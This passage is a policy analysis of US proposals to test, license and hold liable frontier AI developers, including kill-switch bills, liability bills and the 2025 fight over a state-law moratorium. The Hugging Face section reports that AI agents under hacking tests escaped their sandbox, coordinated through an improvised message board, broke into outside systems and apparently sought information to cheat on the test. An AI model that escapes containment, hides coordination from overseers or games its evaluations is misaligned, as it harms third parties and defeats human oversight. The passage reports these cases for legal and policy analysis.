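Other proposals put the power to stop a model somewhere between these two. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce could license independent organizations to assess the companies. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. In September 2026, Senate leader John Thune, Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were also negotiating a bill. Under that bill, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof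 of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors.

| Proposal | Which models | Developer's main duty | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 framework | Models like GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses | Hold a license | Refuse the license |
| S. 2938 | More than 10^26 operations | Take part in federal tests | Only if the developer doesn't take part |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | Audits, safety assessments, incident reports | Emergency order for an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
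| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in computing costs and $500 million in yearly revenue | Keep a working shutdown method | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Not settled | Show reasonable precautions | Under discussion, with a right to challenge in court |

Hawley's bill is thus weaker than the letter that Steve Bannon and others signed in May, and it gives the government less power to stop a release than Jay Obernolte's bill does. It also does not grant the power to delay a release, which most Republicans told pollsters they would accept.

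### The fear of a federal veto

Opponents object that a government able to delay a product can use that power for other purposes. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, makes this argument most fully. It attacks a bill by Marsha Blackburn that contains nearly the same program. The foundation wants the government to test models, but by agreement with the companies, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department already does. It thinks Washington settled this argument when it set up CAISI as a voluntary partner rather than an "FDA for AI models".

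Hawley's defenders can answer that his bill contains no veto, and that the government already has one and uses it without published rules. A group of senators complained in the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that the Commerce Department used a rarely invoked authority on June 12, 2026, to make Anthropic suspend a model. They called the administration's approach ad hoc and unpredictable. In an accompanying release from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), they asked for a clear public framework to replace "opaque, case-by-case restrictions". The administration also reviews frontier models before their wider release but has not published how. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the document describing the process, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

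This is a good argument for a statute but a weaker one for S. 2938. The bill would leave the existing powers in place and add classified tests with no deadline. A company that fears arbitrary treatment would be safer under a law that sets a standard for blocking a model, as the FRONTIER Act does, and allows an appeal to a federal court, which the Senate negotiators were discussing.

### Stolen weights

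The Foundation for American Innovation argues that sending a frontier model's weights to the government gives foreign spies another place to steal them. The weights may represent billions of dollars of research but fit on a thumb drive, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The Energy Department's security record gives reason for concern. The foundation counts 159 successful intrusions there between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks in 2020. In July 2025, foreign hackers breached a plant in Kansas City that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

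Coyle found a related gap in the bill, which does not limit the department's sharing of the information it receives, either on its own initiative or in response to public records requests. Existing law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and classified material from such requests, so the risk from them is smaller than it sounds.

The objection about theft is a serious one for the bill's supporters, because a stolen model is one of the catastrophes they want to prevent. They can reply that the department "may" ask for weights but doesn't have to, and that its staff could run most tests on the developer's own computers. The foundation also admits that the companies' own security sometimes falls short, so the weights are already at some risk. But the bill doesn't require the department to prefer testing on the developer's computers, which is safer. Adding a sentence that requires this wherever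 possible would remove most of the risk.

### A threshold that ages

The number of training operations is easy to check, and a company knows it in advance. But it is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate as engineers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If, for illustration, such improvements halved the requirement every year, a model that needs 3 × 10^26 operations today would need 0.75 × 10^26 in two years and fall outside the bill. By the end of the program's seven years, an equally capable model would need less than a fortieth of the threshold.

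Hawley and Blumenthal foresaw this, so their bill would require the department's plan to account for "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency" and let the Secretary propose a new definition. But Congress would have to approve the change by law, and it may not manage that if it can't pass the original bill. The requirement does protect companies from a Secretary who might lower the threshold to cover small firms. As a compromise, the law could let the Secretary change the threshold within set limits, or let a change take effect unless Congress votes against it.

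The alternatives have their own problems. The AI Kill Switch Act covers a system only if training cost over $100 million at cloud-computing prices and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The revenue test spares small businesses, but it would seem to exempt a new model, which has no previous year of revenue, just when nobody knows what the model can do. It would also exempt an unreleased model. The count of operations in S. 2938 is crude, but it works better on this point.

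### Whether the Energy Department could do it

The bill provides no new money and allows 90 days to build the program. The Foundation for American Innovation calls this an unfunded mandate and sees no reason to duplicate CAISI, which already works with the leading developers and the national laboratories.

The case for the Energy Department is that it runs laboratories that design nuclear weapons, operate some of the world's fastest supercomputers and employ people who can handle classified work on weapons. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, quotes one supporter who saw an "urgent need" to strengthen the department's ability to test advanced systems for strategic risks. Blackburn's bill would keep both offices.

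Even with the right expertise, the department would need money for staff. Congress can appropriate it separately, but until it does, an underfunded program could fail in two ways. The department might accept paperwork in place of tests, which would make participation mean very little. Or it might insist on real tests and take months over each one, which would make the program the hidden veto its critics describe.

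### The attempts to get a vote

S. 2938 went to the Senate commerce committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* records no later action. Blackburn, who sits on that committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her support might be enough to get the bill considered, but the AI industry's opposition could still stop it. As chairman, Cruz could keep the bill in committee by taking no action on it.

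Blackburn had also put the evaluation program into her own TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Title VI of her draft would prohibit developers from deploying AI systems until they have complied with the program, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Bannon endorsed her plan when she announced it in December 2025, as did Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs the Article III Project. Their endorsements are poor evidence that they support testing. The announcement, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), doesn't mention the Energy Department program, which appeared only in a longer summary. Davis praised the bill for protecting creators and for ending the patchwork of state laws. Bannon liked that "tech bros" would face an enforceable standard, which is at least compatible with testing.

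Putting the program inside a bill of nearly 300 pages may win it votes from people who don't care about frontier models. It also exposes the program to opposition from people who object to other parts of the bill, including its copyright rules and its repeal of Section 230.

The best chance for a vote on S. 2938 came in September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about their own companies' products. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, also reported resistance from House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said Congress should "not smother American innovation". The House was about to leave for six weeks, and Trump said existing powers were enough.

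Senate leaders and Cruz, a free-market conservative, were meanwhile working on the other bill. It would rely on the Commerce Department, which Cruz's committee oversees, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that it would also override state AI laws. In some respects it went further than the bill from Hawley, a populist, because the negotiators were discussing a power to block releases. In early December, WPXI reported that Congress still had no consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

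By the end of September, Hawley had turned his attention to liability. At a hearing two weeks after his request for a vote, he rejected proposals to let the AI companies cooperate with one another and help write the rules, answering "no, no, no," according to MeriTalk.

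## Making AI companies liable for harm

By the autumn of 2026, Josh Hawley wanted AI companies to pay for the damage their products cause and prosecutors to be able to charge them. He has proposed three bills with Democrats for this purpose. The earliest, from 2023, would stop AI companies from using Section 230 as a defense. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would treat AI systems as products, like cars or medicines. The AI Agent Accountability Act of October 2026 would extend the law against computer hacking to companies whose AI agents break into other people's systems. None would require a company to test a model or get permission before releasing it.

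### Why populists like lawsuits

Under a licensing law, people who distrust experts would have to rely on a federal office staffed by them. In a lawsuit, a judge and a jury of ordinary citizens decide whether a company did wrong, and the company pays if it did. There is no agency for the industry to capture, and no official can hold up a product to punish a political enemy. "A country governed by experts is not a republic," Hawley wrote in an article quoted in The Lion's *Sen. Hawley*. He meant the engineers and investors of Silicon Valley, but the principle is in tension with his own plan to have the Energy Department evaluate AI models.

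Liability also has a little support inside the Trump administration. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers he opposed giving AI companies a "liability exemption", which he said they were asking for. That is a much weaker position than supporting a new law.

The bills rely on some ideas from the law of accidents. A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Negligence is failing to take those precautions and injuring someone as a result. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. A design defect is a danger in the plan of a product, so every copy has it. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told the Associated Press that a tiger's owner who leaves the cage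 unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does. He thought this was "probably a decent framework" for AI. That owner is negligent, but the traditional rule for wild animals is strict liability, so he would have to pay even if he had locked the cage.

Victims can already sue without Hawley's bills. The law firm Dickinson Wright writes in its review *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that the law generally treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so blaming the software is a poor defense. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie (2026), notes that a California statute bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's subcommittee on September 30 that the common law is flexible enough to cover new technology (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

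Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects AI companies, whether an AI system is legally a product, or whether a company can be guilty of a break-in it never intended. Each of Hawley's bills addresses one of these questions.

### The 2023 bill on Section 230

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (U.S. Senate, 2023) on June 14, 2023. Under the bill, Section 230 would no longer block civil claims or criminal charges against online services over their use or provision of generative AI, which produces new text, images or other media.

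The bill would create no new right to sue and no new penalty. Plaintiffs would still need a claim under existing federal or state law, prosecutors would still need an existing charge, and both would have to prove whatever that law already requires. Senator Josh Hawley's office promised in a press release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, to "empower" Americans harmed by generative AI to sue, but the bill would only remove one of the company's defenses.

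Section 230 may not protect AI companies much anyway. It covers other people's posts, and a chatbot writes its own answers, so a court could well decide that the company gets no protection for them. The bill matters even less for catastrophic harm, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers, because that doesn't involve publishing anyone's post.

The senators kept the protection for platforms that remove objectionable material in good faith. This avoided the dispute over content moderation that had divided their parties, but the bill still met resistance from both left and right. Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) describes a letter opposing it from a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. In December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill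 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill expired with that Congress on January 3, 2025, according to BillTrack50's *US S1993*.

Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment and give AI developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

### The AI LEAD Act

Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, with Hawley as cosponsor. The bill would create a federal right to sue over harm from an AI system. It defines "AI system" so broadly that a shop's sales-forecasting software would count. It has no threshold for computing power or company size, so it would cover the small, Trump-friendly company in the earlier example.

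To win against a developer, a claimant would have to show that one of the following was probably true:

- The developer designed the system carelessly, and this caused the harm.
- The developer failed to give adequate instructions or warnings, and this caused the harm.
- The system did not live up to a specific promise the developer had made about it, and this caused the harm.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, even if the person using it was misusing it in a foreseeable way.

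Under strict liability, the last of these, a developer who had taken "all possible care" would still have to pay. A claimant alleging careless design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For a car, an engineer can point to a better brake, but someone suing over a frontier model would need to hire experts who could explain how the company should have trained it. The bill makes this somewhat easier by excusing the claimant from proving an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable" and by allowing a court to infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened. It doesn't make clear whether the alternative-design rule also applies to strict liability claims.

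The bill's most useful wording on loss of control is in its definition of "design", which includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the product. A developer could not escape liability just by pointing out that nobody intended the model to deceive its operators.

The bill would let individuals sue, alone or as a class, as well as the US attorney general and any state attorney general. It does not list companies, although its headings refer to harm to "business or consumer" and its definition of a claimant includes corporations. Read literally, the bill would not let a hospital company sue over an AI agent that crashed its computers, but it would let the hospital's patients sue. This looks like a drafting mistake that would be easy to fix.

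A winning claimant could get damages, legal costs and a court order against the company. The bill does not cap damages. The US attorney general could also seek civil penalties, for which the bill sets no amount. The bill would void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, a term the bill might well make unenforceable.

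The sponsors designed the bill mainly around children. Its findings mention teenagers who died after conversations with chatbots. RiverBender's *Durbin, Hawley, Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* reports that Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, and it lists endorsers including several child-safety groups and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. The bill would also apply to suits over harm that happened before it became law. That would help families who have already lost a child, but it can't change how companies acted before then. Barnes & Thornburg thinks the provision could raise due process concerns.

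The bill does not clearly cover damage that a model causes before its release. Both the strict liability claim and the alternative-design rule refer to the time of sale or distribution, and a company still testing a model has not yet sold or distributed it.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley's 2026 bill deals with this last situation better because it builds on hacking law, which doesn't depend on a sale. The 40-year-old federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. Victims can also sue under it if they lose at least $5,000, according to Dickinson Wright.

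The difficulty is intent. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a law-firm analysis, notes that the statute already covers recklessness and argues that it might apply to a company that runs a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off. But the provision it cites covers reckless damage only if the break-in itself was intentional. The analysis also relies on a 1991 decision upholding the conviction of a man whose program spread across many computers without further direction. He released that program on purpose, though, while no AI company seems to have told its agents to attack anyone.

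Former federal officials disagree about how far the statute reaches. Michael Zweiback, who used to lead cybercrime prosecutions in Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thought it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the attacks. FBI director Kash Patel took a narrow view when Hawley questioned him, suggesting that the bureau would pursue people who build models in order to commit crimes.

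Hawley and Murphy announced a bill on hacking by AI agents on October 1. According to MeriTalk, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators or developers from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit a hacking offense.

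The word "recklessly" will need careful drafting. MeriTalk's summary of the bill applies it to the agent, but it is unclear how a jury would judge software's state of mind. Hawley's September 29 Washington Post article, as quoted in MeriTalk's earlier report, is clearer because it applies the standard to users, who are liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

Developers would face both criminal and civil liability. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time". Hawley had already proposed criminal penalties for AI companies in his GUARD Act on chatbots and minors, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026). But a prosecutor would still have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt which executive knew what.

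*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Hawley as pushing for "strict developer liability". The bill is milder, since a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing. Ohm did urge Congress at the September hearing to adopt strict liability for developers.

The bill also lacks part of the appeal that lawsuits have for populists, because only a prosecutor can bring a criminal charge. Federal prosecutors answer to an attorney general whom the president appoints, so an administration friendly to the AI companies could choose not to enforce the law. State attorneys general could partly make up for this. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under existing law.

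### The Hugging Face intrusion under the 2026 bill

The best available test case for the bill is a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents. According to Mondaq's analysis, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack when, on July 9, the models found a way out of the test environment. Two days later they got into Hugging Face's systems, where they carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents they were. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), OpenAI identified them as its own on July 21, and about 700 agents had taken part. They were apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on the test.

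The Constitution forbids punishing people for something that wasn't a crime when they did it, so the bill could have led to charges over the July attack only if it had already been in force.

OpenAI would have been both developer and operator, because it had built the models and was running them itself. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype used only inside the company, according to Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking*. Hugging Face was only the victim. Responsibility would have been harder to divide if OpenAI had supplied the same agents to a security firm that ran the test. The firm would then have been the operator, and a court would have had to ask separately what each company knew.

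It would be easy to prove that OpenAI knew the models might be able to hack, because it was measuring that ability. It is less clear whether OpenAI had reason to expect an escape. The company called the behavior "unexpected" and "unprecedented". But Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation told a panel in Washington that the trouble developed during a training run between May and July, and that the agents were coordinating through an improvised message board before they reached the internet. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that Mehta's account raised questions about how well OpenAI had isolated and monitored the agents and how fast it had reacted. If OpenAI's staff noticed the message board early and let the run continue, a jury might not accept that the escape was unexpected.

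The case would then depend on the safeguards. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' guardrails against hacking because it was relying on the isolated environment to contain them. That environment still had one link to the outside world. OpenAI could argue that nobody can measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try, and that isolation was a reasonable substitute for guardrails. A prosecutor could answer that a company testing models skilled at hacking should have assumed they would attack that link.

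Hugging Face would probably have a good civil case if the bill let victims sue developers for damages. A criminal conviction looks doubtful for a first incident of its kind. It would be much more likely after a second, because no company could then claim to be surprised.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had gotten into the systems of three organizations. It blamed a "misconfiguration" that had left some test environments connected to the internet. That sounds more like carelessness than a decision to take a risk. But a test environment accidentally left online is hard to call a reasonable safeguard, so the bill might treat an ordinary mistake as a crime. Several people at the panel Keith attended warned against assuming that a developer has criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

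### When the damage is larger than the company

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a company is worth $50 billion and plans to release a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so any precaution that removes the risk for less is worth taking. But the company can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million. Spending $200 million to remove the risk would therefore not be worth it to the shareholders, even though it would prevent $1 billion in expected damage.

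The AI LEAD Act offers one way around this. If the developer is insolvent, a company that only uses the AI system can be liable for as much as the developer would have been. This gives large customers a reason to ask about safety before they buy. The rule could also ruin a hospital whose only mistake was its choice of supplier, and the hospital's right to recover the money from a bankrupt developer would be worthless.

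Compulsory insurance is another possibility. The panel that Keith covered discussed copying the Price-Anderson Act, the law on insurance and liability for nuclear power plants. Insurers would charge AI companies for their risk in advance, and careless developers would pay more. However, the panelists noted that AI changes too fast for insurers to price its risks easily. Different companies' systems may also share weaknesses, so many claims could arrive at once. Price-Anderson also limits the nuclear industry's liability for an accident, which would be hard to defend to a politician who says "if you break it, you pay for it".

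The threat of prison doesn't depend on a company's assets. The chief executive of a company that is certain to go bankrupt after a disaster may not care whether the damages are $50 billion or $1 trillion, but he will care about going to prison. This is an advantage of the 2026 bill for severe harm. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would do nothing about a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon. A severe enough disaster might also leave no courts to hear the case.

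### Proving who caused it

Even a company that can afford to pay will do so only if someone proves that it caused the harm. In the biological weapons example, the attacker might have used the model alongside textbooks and other AI systems. His victims would have to show that the attack probably would not have happened without the model. The company's records might settle the question if he had used the model through its website, but the company might have no records if he had downloaded the model and run it on his own computer.

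The AI LEAD Act handles the legal side of this fairly well. A developer is strictly liable for harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a court could not excuse the developer just because a criminal was involved. A developer would escape strict liability if someone else's changes to the model were the sole cause of the harm and the developer could not reasonably have anticipated them. Establishing the facts would still be difficult, and Keith's panelists thought it especially hard when several people have modified a published model.

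Hacking victims face a similar problem, because they can't sue if they don't know whose AI attacked them. Two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models entered did not notice until Anthropic told them. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a software registry, to pause new signups. According to Dickinson Wright, independent researchers later traced the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some of the packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI said it was investigating. Liability therefore works much better alongside a law that makes companies report such incidents.

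### Deterrence before anyone is hurt

Hawley argues that the threat of lawsuits will make companies take care before harm occurs. MeriTalk reports that he told his subcommittee companies would probably train their agents more carefully if they knew they would be liable. This is plausible for ordinary accidents but less convincing for a kind of disaster that has never happened. Managers may not believe in such a disaster, and a company racing its competitors may accept a small risk of ruin to avoid a large risk of losing.

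Courts could sometimes step in before anyone is harmed. The AI LEAD Act lets judges issue orders against a company, but it appears to require that someone has already suffered harm. The 2026 bill would allow state and federal attorneys general to act against an attempted hacking offense before it did any damage. Uthmeier's lawsuit goes much further under existing law, asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". If he won, OpenAI would in effect need a license, though from a judge in one case instead of a federal agency.

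Liability could also discourage some behavior that reduces risk, such as Anthropic's search for its own incidents and its decision to disclose them. A company has a reason to search less hard if its executives might go to prison for what they find. Chris Painter, who runs the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, told the subcommittee that companies should share more information about such incidents. Heavy penalties could lead them to share less. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring companies to report incidents and giving lighter penalties to those that report quickly.

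Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another group that evaluates AI models, recommended at the same hearing that companies be required to allow evaluations during development and internal use. These tests could themselves become risky, because testers sometimes have to switch off safeguards to see what a model can do. Mondaq's analysis advises companies to record why they reduced a safeguard, how they planned to contain the model and who approved it, since these records can help them in court. Keeping such records may not lead to better decisions.

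Liability would probably do more to prevent a catastrophe if Congress combined it with testing. Under the AI LEAD Act, a product that violates an applicable safety law counts as defective for the risks that law is meant to reduce. If Congress also required testing, a company that skipped the tests could be much easier to sue. At the September hearing, Blumenthal urged support for the testing bill he and Hawley had introduced a year earlier.

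### The free-speech objection

The letter against the 2023 bill warned that the bill would threaten freedom of expression. If a company could be sued over anything its chatbot wrote, it might make the chatbot refuse to discuss politics or medicine at all. This objection applies more strongly to the AI LEAD Act, because the harms it covers include emotional distress, injury to reputation and "distortion of a person's behavior". A company worried about being sued for emotional distress might restrict its chatbot in ways that conservatives would regard as censorship.

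According to its findings, the bill works "without implicating expressive speech", but judges would not have to accept that. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* notes that the First Amendment protects social media platforms from a duty of care over the speech they recommend, while its effect on AI companies is unsettled. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead, according to Dickinson Wright. This early ruling is encouraging for the bill's supporters but doesn't settle the matter.

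The First Amendment objection is weakest where the harm is most severe. Breaking into a bank's computers is conduct, whatever words or code the agent uses to do it, so the objection poses little threat to the 2026 bill in such a case. A model that explains how to make a biological weapon is a harder case because its output is text.

### The objection about innovation

The free-market R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* predicted that the 2023 bill "could stop the next digital revolution before it starts". This seems exaggerated, since the bill would have removed a defense that may not exist. Reason makes a more modest complaint about the AI LEAD Act, arguing that developers would spend time and money on making their products safer that they could otherwise spend on keeping America's lead in AI. Hawley could accept this description,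 since his bill is meant to make companies spend more on safety. Whether the spending is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents, which Reason doesn't estimate.

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) also objects on principle. It compares the 2026 bill to making a car manufacturer pay when robbers use one of its cars for a getaway. The comparison is fair for some cases of misuse, because a company that took reasonable precautions should not have to pay for every crime its customers commit. The 2026 bill would already spare such a developer. But the comparison does not fit the Hugging Face incident, in which the AI left its developer's systems and entered someone else's without a criminal directing it.

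Small developers have a better complaint about the AI LEAD Act. Its strict liability rule would apply to a startup with five employees, and one large judgment could close a company that small, while a company such as Google could pay it. Congress could limit strict liability to frontier models, but that would exclude many of the chatbots that worry parents, and those parents are among the bill's most important supporters.

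## The fight over federal limits on state AI laws

Conservative populists won their clearest victory over the AI industry in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. The White House and its allies in Congress have since tried several other ways to override state AI laws, but none had become a statute by December 2026. The victory is good evidence that populists can help stop a law the industry wants, but weaker evidence that they can pass one it opposes. Few of the Republicans who fought the moratorium were thinking about catastrophic risk.

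### How the moratorium got into the budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed the moratorium in 2024. Its supporters argued that Congress needed time to write one set of national rules, and that AI companies shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of state rules in the meantime. According to Nguyen's Verge article, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Ted Cruz raised the idea at a Senate hearing and the House commerce committee then added it to the budget bill. The House passed the bill in May 2025.

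At least one member, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the moratorium without knowing it was in the 940-page bill. She admitted this about two weeks later, called the moratorium "a violation of state rights", and threatened to vote against the whole bill if the Senate sent it back with the moratorium still in it. Her threat was worth taking seriously because Republicans had only a small majority in the House.

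The Byrd Rule limits non-budgetary provisions, so the Senate couldn't simply copy the House's ban. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. According to Inside Privacy, states would have had to observe a "temporary pause" on AI regulation to stay eligible for additional money from the federal broadband program. The Senate parliamentarian then asked for changes, and Cruz offered states a new $500 million fund instead, StateScoop reports. A state could now keep its AI laws by giving up the money.

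This solved the procedural problem, but Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans disliked putting popular internet grants at risk and that others thought their states already had valuable AI rules. Bannon said that Cruz was making Republican states choose between protecting their citizens from AI and getting rural internet.

### The compromise and its collapse

Josh Hawley opposed the moratorium from early on. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to the party's leaders in Congress. They praised the rest of the bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", but would not support a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens", as Woolf quotes the letter. Around 40 state attorneys general also objected (Nguyen counts 37), and so did more than 260 state lawmakers, according to MeriTalk.

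Marsha Blackburn was the moratorium's most outspoken Republican critic in the Senate until the last weekend of June, when she and Cruz agreed on a compromise. It cut the ban to five years and spared some state laws on child safety. But it would still have stopped states from passing laws that put burdens on the use of AI, and a state couldn't have been sure which of its laws would survive. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the wording about burdens could lead to a lot of litigation, according to IAPP.

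On the morning of June 30, Mike Davis phoned Bannon and told him the compromise was "actually worse than the original". The two men spent much of the day attacking it on *War Room* and asking listeners to call their senators. Bannon also spoke to Blackburn and promised her his audience's support if she backed out. At about 6 p.m. he announced that she had. Two hours later she confirmed it, saying that Cruz's provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". By 9 p.m. she had filed an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely, with Democrat Maria Cantwell as cosponsor.

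Davis was also trying to keep Trump quiet. The Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports his claim that he texted the president and advised him to stay neutral. David Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Cruz were pressing for an endorsement, and Trump had reportedly approved the compromise over the weekend. The moratorium's supporters expected a public statement at 1 a.m., but none came. The Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m.

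Most accounts of Bannon's and Davis's influence come from the two men themselves. A spokeswoman for Blackburn denied that Bannon had persuaded the senator to abandon the deal. Davis said that 3,000 people had contacted senators a total of 9,000 times. Even if every contact went to one of the 53 Republicans, each office would have received an average of about 170, enough for staff to notice but not a mass protest.

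The timing is better evidence for the two men's account. The governors had already objected, yet on Monday morning the moratorium still seemed to have the votes, even to people who wanted it to fail. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recalls its writer's remark that day that AI safety groups kept losing every major policy fight. That changed within 24 hours, and Republican staffers and lobbyists who were following the votes credited Bannon and Davis. But Trump's silence may have mattered more than the phone calls, because an endorsement would have given loyal senators a reason to hold firm.

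### What the 99 to 1 vote measured

The Congressional Record (2025) lists the vote as number 363, on Blackburn's amendment 2814, with 99 senators in favor and one against. It gives the amendment's purpose as striking "the section relating to support for artificial intelligence". Senators could vote to delete this section of the bill without endorsing any particular rule for AI companies.

The count also greatly overstates how many Republicans opposed the moratorium. The Senate then had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, including independents who caucused with them. Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky brought the opposition to 50, one short of a majority. Susan Collins of Maine then joined them, and the moratorium probably could no longer pass. The Congressional Record also lists Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as a cosponsor of the amendment, and Woolf names Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among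 the rebels. So six Republicans are known to have opposed the moratorium from evidence other than the final vote.

The other 46 Republicans who voted to remove the moratorium included Cruz, its chief sponsor in the Senate. Once his side had lost, voting to keep it would have achieved nothing, and opponents could have used the vote in advertisements about "AI amnesty" for technology companies. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. He had just announced his retirement, which he said gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Tillis is only one senator, but his vote suggests that some of the 46 agreed with him and voted the other way out of caution.

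That caution is a kind of populist influence. Nguyen calls the result a "blatant demonstration of MAGA political capital", since nearly every Republican preferred not to be seen on the industry's side. But a senator risks very little by joining a winning side at four in the morning, so the vote can't show how many of the 46 would take a risk to regulate AI.

Even the six took less of a risk than it might appear. According to the final roll call in the Congressional Record, Blackburn, Hawley, Johnson and Murkowski voted for the budget bill later that morning, and it passed 51 to 50 with the vice president's vote. The White House then said that Trump fully supported the Senate's version. Senators could remove the moratorium and still give the president his bill, an option they would not have with an AI safety bill that he opposed.

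### Why Republicans objected

The governors' letter was about states' rights. A governor can want the state to decide whether to regulate AI without wanting any AI rules. Supporters of the moratorium replied that AI crosses state borders and that the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce. Eric Lucero, a Republican state lawmaker in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that many other industries already cope with different state and local rules.

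Child safety was a separate motive. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote to Cruz because her legislature had just passed a law to protect children from some uses of AI. She told Woolf that the moratorium would undo that work. The Texas legislature meets every two years and had already adjourned, so it couldn't have responded until 2027.

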